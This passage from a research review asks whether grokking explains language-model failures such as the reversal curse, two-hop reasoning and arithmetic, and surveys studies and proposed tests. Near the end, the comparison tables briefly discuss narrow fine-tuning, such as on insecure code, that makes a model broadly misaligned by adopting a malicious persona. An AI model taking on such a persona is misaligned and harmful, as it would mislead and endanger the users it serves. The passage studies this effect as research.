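Other failures have shrunk only slightly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Philippe Laban and colleagues repeated their own test of how accurate models are when a user spreads a task over several messages. Compared with giving the same information in one message, accuracy fell by 39% in the original models and 33% in newer ones, so the newer loss is about 0.85 times the original.

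Old results remain useful if researchers word them carefully. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion still holds after models and their surroundings change. A statement that GPT-4 scored 68% on a given date stays true, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" can become false with the next release. The newest model tested in one study from the paper's sample was about 287 days old, although the journal had accepted the study only three days before publication. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) sees more value in failures that several obsolete models share, because these may reflect a basic limitation of the technology. The reversal curse, for example, has appeared in models of very different sizes from several developers.

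Re-testing also becomes harder as companies withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its study no longer answered queries when checked in August 2026. If a critic later finds a flaw in a test, nobody can run the corrected version on the withdrawn models. Researchers can avoid this by including open models and keeping copies of the weights, which also lets them look for the circuits behind a failure.

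## Whether grokking mechanisms could account for the cases

Grokking can explain these failures only if something like it happens in large language models. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that it does. They point out that test performance normally follows training performance closely in large-scale training. Researchers have seen grokking mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and to produce it elsewhere they have usually had to make a network's starting weights much larger. A study from the same month claims to have found it in ordinary pretraining.

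### Late improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using ten copies saved at equal intervals during pretraining. A language model trains on general text and takes its tests on specific tasks, so they had to measure memorisation and generalisation separately:

- **Memorisation.** They took 10,000 pretraining texts from each of four fields: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. A text counts as memorised from a given step if, at that step and every later step t, ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ. Here ℓ is the model's average loss per token on the text, T is the last saved step, and ε and δ are small thresholds. The loss must therefore be low and stay close to its final value.
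- **Generalisation.** They briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, then tested it on standard questions from the same field.

Test scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and mathematics and code required more memorised texts than the other fields. The model did not begin to generalise all at once. When the researchers paired groups of texts with the most similar groups of questions, they found a delay between memorisation and generalisation in every pair, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this local grokking.

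They also looked for internal changes during the delay. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. After the model had memorised a set of texts, it began to send different texts through more similar sequences of experts. The average difference between these sequences correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, while training loss tracked accuracy much less well. This resembles the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues found while the loss curve was flat. But the correlations were calculated from at most ten saved copies of the model, and any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy that rises steadily.

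Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two objections to Li and colleagues' study. The fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the improvement, and the study defines grokking by training loss without a held-out validation set. Li and colleagues partly answer the first objection, since they varied the extent of the fine-tuning and report that their set-up was robust.

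A more serious problem is that a low, stable loss does not show memorisation, because a model that has learned to predict a kind of text will also have a low loss on a particular example of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, which is generalisation by the ordinary definition. They also concentrated on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time, and grouped them by when it began to do so, so each group was bound to show a jump at some point. The study gives good evidence that skills can improve after the loss on related texts has levelled off, but not that a general solution replaced a memorised one.

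### Grammar that models learn late

Muckatira and colleagues tried to build a clearer comparison. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the training text contained the decisive phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", word for word. They then measured the lag

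Δt = t(unexposed) − t(exposed),

where each t is the first saved step at which accuracy reached 80% on pairs without or with such a phrase in the training text.

Of the 67 sets of sentence pairs in the test, six suited the method, and five of those showed lags of 100 to 900 steps in a training run of 2,000. Random divisions of the same sentences rarely produced lags that long. Overall training loss fell smoothly even though the models learned different points of grammar at different times, so a smooth average can hide separate delays.

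However, the lag need not come from memorisation. The words in phrases that occur in web text are probably more common than the words in phrases that do not, and the random divisions do not control for this. Throughout training, the models were also trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rules. The delays were short compared with the thousandfold delay in the best-known grokking run.

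Longer delays appeared in an artificial grammar task. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For a statement such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since both rules pick "does". The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?".

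The networks soon handled new sentences of the kind they were trained on. At that point, their average accuracy was still below 40% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but it rose to nearly 90% after 300,000 steps. Partly because they had stopped training too soon, earlier researchers had concluded that transformers cannot learn the structural rule. This result matters as an example of delayed success on out-of-distribution inputs, because most grokking experiments test only new samples from the training distribution.

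It only weakly supports the efficiency theory, though, because the weights grew larger in all the networks and their size did not predict which networks would learn the structural rule. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. The best predictor was how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree of nested phrases.

The training data also determined which rule the network learned. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples the same and varied a second task, in which the network only had to copy statements. None of 50 runs learned the structural rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most runs learned it when every copied statement had one. With a mixture, some runs swung between the rules throughout training, and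 every run that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. In this task, the network moves from one general rule to another, whereas in ordinary grokking it starts by memorising. Long training makes this change possible only if the data favours the better rule.

### Critical data size and spare capacity

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, produced grokking on real text. They multiplied a one-layer transformer's starting weights by ten, then trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It soon classified its training reviews almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. After about 350,000 steps, its accuracy on new reviews jumped to about 87%.

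The critical data size here is the smallest number of training examples with which a network eventually reaches a chosen test accuracy. It differs from the critical dataset size of the efficiency theory, which compares two circuits. With far fewer examples, the network only memorised. Near the critical size, it generalised late. With many more examples, it memorised and generalised at almost the same time. The transition was smoother for reviews than for modular addition. On a larger set of reviews, from the website Yelp, using only a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

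This suggests why grokking would be hard to see in large language models even if the same mechanism operated in them. They train on so much data that a general solution may follow memorisation too closely for anyone to notice a delay. But the experiment can't confirm this, because the enlarged weights caused the delay it observed.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, added the size of the model to the efficiency theory. Larger networks can memorise more examples. In their modular addition experiments, larger networks also needed fewer examples to generalise. Together these two limits give four outcomes:

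| Number of training examples | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within the network's memory, but below the critical dataset size | It only memorises |
| Close to the critical dataset size | It partly generalises, late |
| Above the critical dataset size, but still within its memory | It groks |
| More than it can memorise | It memorises some examples, then generalises as its training accuracy rises |

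Huang and colleagues call the outcome in the last row "progression". The network generalises because it cannot otherwise reduce its training error, and its weights grow as it generalises. In grokking, the training error is already close to zero before the network generalises, and the weights shrink. Pretraining as a whole probably resembles progression more than grokking, since a language model cannot memorise trillions of tokens word for word. If so, explaining a late improvement during pretraining would not require a preference for efficient circuits.

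The same researchers offer an explanation of emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in small ones. They trained networks on 3,000 additions and 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers, which could only be memorised. The networks failed on new additions until they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that had to learn only addition. Pretraining may work similarly, with a model acquiring general skills only once it has capacity left over from storing facts.

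This could help to explain why the strongest models can now combine facts without written steps, which GPT-4 rarely could. But newer models also differ in their training data and methods. In the experiment, doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the size at which networks succeeded, though it should have mattered if they had been short of capacity.

The effect of size is also inconsistent between studies. Huang and colleagues found that a network 64 units wide needed about 3,000 examples, while one half as wide needed 4,000. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, larger networks needed more data. They used a different task, enlarged starting weights and a different definition of success, any of which could explain the difference. Even in modular arithmetic, delayed generalisation does not occur reliably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) explains the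 delay by comparing the time a network needs to memorise with the time it needs to generalise. The range of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus grew, and at moduli of 193, 197 and 199 no tested size showed a delay in all ten runs. We therefore can't use these experiments to calculate how much data a large language model would need to learn a given skill.

### Most text appears only once

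The main objection to grokking in pretraining is that language models are trained on most of their text only about once. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on each addition around 10,000 times before it generalised. Memorising a document helps little if the model is never trained on it again. The training loss is also measured mostly on text that is new to the model, which leaves little room for a gap between training and test performance.

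Even if a document appears only once, the facts and patterns in it may recur in thousands of others. The relevant dataset for a skill is all the examples of that skill in the pretraining text, and different skills may cross their thresholds at different times. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a general circuit becomes more efficient than memorisation at 1,200 examples. The model reaches that threshold after 12 billion tokens if the text contains 100 new examples of the skill per billion tokens, and after 1.2 trillion if it contains only one per billion. The overall loss might not show either crossing.

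This reply is consistent with the different delays that Li and colleagues and Muckatira and colleagues report, but it makes grokking harder to detect. A model that crosses the threshold in this way improves after receiving new examples, as it would in ordinary learning. To distinguish grokking from ordinary learning, researchers could insert a fixed set of invented facts early in pretraining, repeat only those facts later, and check whether the model begins to generalise from them long after learning them.

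The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where a model often sees the same examples many times. Much of the evidence on reversed facts, two-hop questions and narrow training comes from fine-tuning experiments.

Late improvement alone would not identify the mechanism. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the two-hop experiment with networks whose layers share their weights. In an ordinary run, a network first learned to identify the bridge entity for held-out facts and learned to use it much later. The researchers then added two-hop examples in which the held-out facts appeared only in the second lookup. The accuracy curve looked similar, again rising late, and the difference was visible only in the internal states, where the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. After further training on new facts, this network failed to combine them with old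 ones.

### The six failures and the five signs

The table shows which of the five signs of grokking each failure has. A sign counts as untested if the main studies of that failure did not look for it or were inconclusive. Two-hop questions have two rows because the result depends on whether a network has already used the facts in other two-hop examples.

| Failure | Delayed improvement | Data threshold | Effect of weight decay | Reversibility | Two competing circuits | Main argument |
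|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Long training failed on a small dataset, but nobody has tracked a large run |
| Two-hop questions, facts used in other chains | Shown | Shown | Shown (speed only) | Untested | Untested | Small networks succeed late, and sooner with more two-hop examples |
| Two-hop questions, facts learned only singly | Contradicted | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | The upper layers lack the fact, however long training lasts |
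| Arithmetic | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Related circuits exist, but nobody has watched them form from the start |
| Changed details | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Some errors come from general rules, not memorised answers |
| Form of the prompt | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested | More examples of the same kind strengthen the habit |
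| Narrow training | Contradicted | Shown (weakly) | Untested | Untested | Untested | The general solution is more efficient, but there is no delay |

Two-hop questions provide the only direct evidence, and even there researchers have identified the generalising circuit without isolating and removing a memorising one. Grokking also does not explain why larger models fail on separately learned facts. An ordinary transformer still scored zero on such facts after it had stopped relying on memorised answers for the others, so competition from memorisation was not the obstacle.

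He and colleagues add a further limit, concluding that grokking slowly connects stored facts to a path that already exists and does not create a new ability to reason. Their networks took about a million steps to reach the solution, but reached the same one within 300,000 when given two-hop examples that used every held-out fact in both positions. When they taught a successful network 2,000 new facts, it could immediately use a new fact for the first lookup but not for the second, so it had not learned a skill that applied to any fact it might acquire.

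Arithmetic most closely matches grokking in mechanism, since pretrained models and small grokking networks both represent numbers as waves. But similar circuits can form in different ways, and the study of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining started tracking the model too late to show how its rules for arithmetic first arose.

**Reversed facts** are the most promising case for a new experiment. Small networks learned to reverse pairs of symbols in one experiment but not in another that used far less data. A data threshold could explain this, but the experiments also differed in other ways. To test it, researchers would have to vary the number of reversible facts and the weight decay separately, and record accuracy throughout training.

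Failures on **changed details** differ in whether the model seems to have memorised or generalised badly. In the 15-puzzle and car wash experiments, models seem to have applied general rules where these did not hold. More training on the same data would not push them to treat the exceptions differently. The cipher errors are closer to memorisation, because the models gave familiar text instead of the right answer, but nobody has tested whether longer training reduces these errors.

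Failures caused by the form of the prompt conflict with the efficiency theory. In grokking, more examples of the same kind favour the general solution, but for Tülu 3, more denials about inventions only strengthened the tendency to deny true facts.

In **narrow training**, the general solution is the unwanted one, unlike in most grokking studies. It is efficient in a way similar to a generalising circuit, but it appears without the delay that characterises grokking. The apparent threshold in the amount of training data arises because models trained on less data had barely learned the narrow habit.

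The empty column for reversibility is the most serious gap, because ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the efficiency theory in small networks. Two-hop questions offer a straightforward test. By the earlier count of stored facts, memorising and generalising are equally efficient when φ, the ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts, is 1. If every fact takes the same resources to store, a network that has learned to combine facts should return to memorisation when training continues with all the atomic facts but a φ far below 1. The switch may happen at a lower ratio than this count predicts, because some facts need only one copy. The questions based on Wikipedia had a ratio of about 0.5, so the test would also be relevant to natural data.

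### Grokking and the other explanations

Researchers have proposed five other kinds of explanation for these failures. For each, the table gives a result that it explains better than grokking and a result for which grokking has the advantage:

| Explanation | Result that it explains better | Result that grokking explains better |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Models learned to reverse facts when training made them predict the first entity, and not when it was always visible | A network began to combine facts long after it had fitted the data, although its objective had not changed |
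| Architecture | Facts learned singly worked in comparisons but not in two-hop questions | Stronger weight decay made the same network succeed sooner |
| Data statistics and spurious cues | Tülu 3 stopped writing "I hope it is correct" when researchers deleted the phrase from its data | A network lost the rule for addition when it continued training on a small random sample of the same sums |
| Failed recall | Passing internal states through earlier layers again corrected many two-hop answers without further training | A network came to answer sums that it had never seen, so it had no stored answers to recall |
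| Inferred personas | Insecure code had no broad effect when the user had asked for it | A model with a narrow bad habit became broadly misaligned when the penalty on general changes ended |

In the last row, grokking has the advantage only because the idea of efficiency helps to explain why the model does not adopt a character who is malicious about medicine alone.

Most of these explanations can be true together because they concern different steps. The training objective determines which predictions a model has to get right, and the data determines which solutions get them right. The architecture affects what each solution must store, and efficiency can influence which solution training selects. The two-hop experiments involve all four. An ordinary transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers, but training favours that copy only if a two-hop example uses it. With enough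 such examples, the general solution becomes more efficient than memorising every answer. Failed recall describes what happens when someone asks for a fact that the model has stored in the wrong place.

Grokking can be tested against other explanations when they predict different results for the same experiment. If grokking explains the failures on two-hop questions about facts learned separately, much longer training should eventually help. If the cause is architectural, longer training should help only if the layers can share facts. The evidence clearly favours the architectural explanation. For wrong denials about inventions, the effect of adding more denials likewise favours spurious cues over grokking.

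There are two competing explanations for why models fail on reversed facts, and neither involves grokking. One is that the model stores the fact in only one direction. The other is that it stores the association in both directions but fails to recall it in reverse. Multiple-choice results for newly learned facts favour the first explanation.

For narrow training, a general drift away from the post-trained assistant is an alternative to the persona explanation. Such drift accounted for much of the measured spillover, but it would not by itself lead a model trained on old bird names to describe the United States as it was in the 19th century. Both processes probably contribute. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by subtracting the average effect of fine-tuning on other traits, then looking for a persona in what remains.
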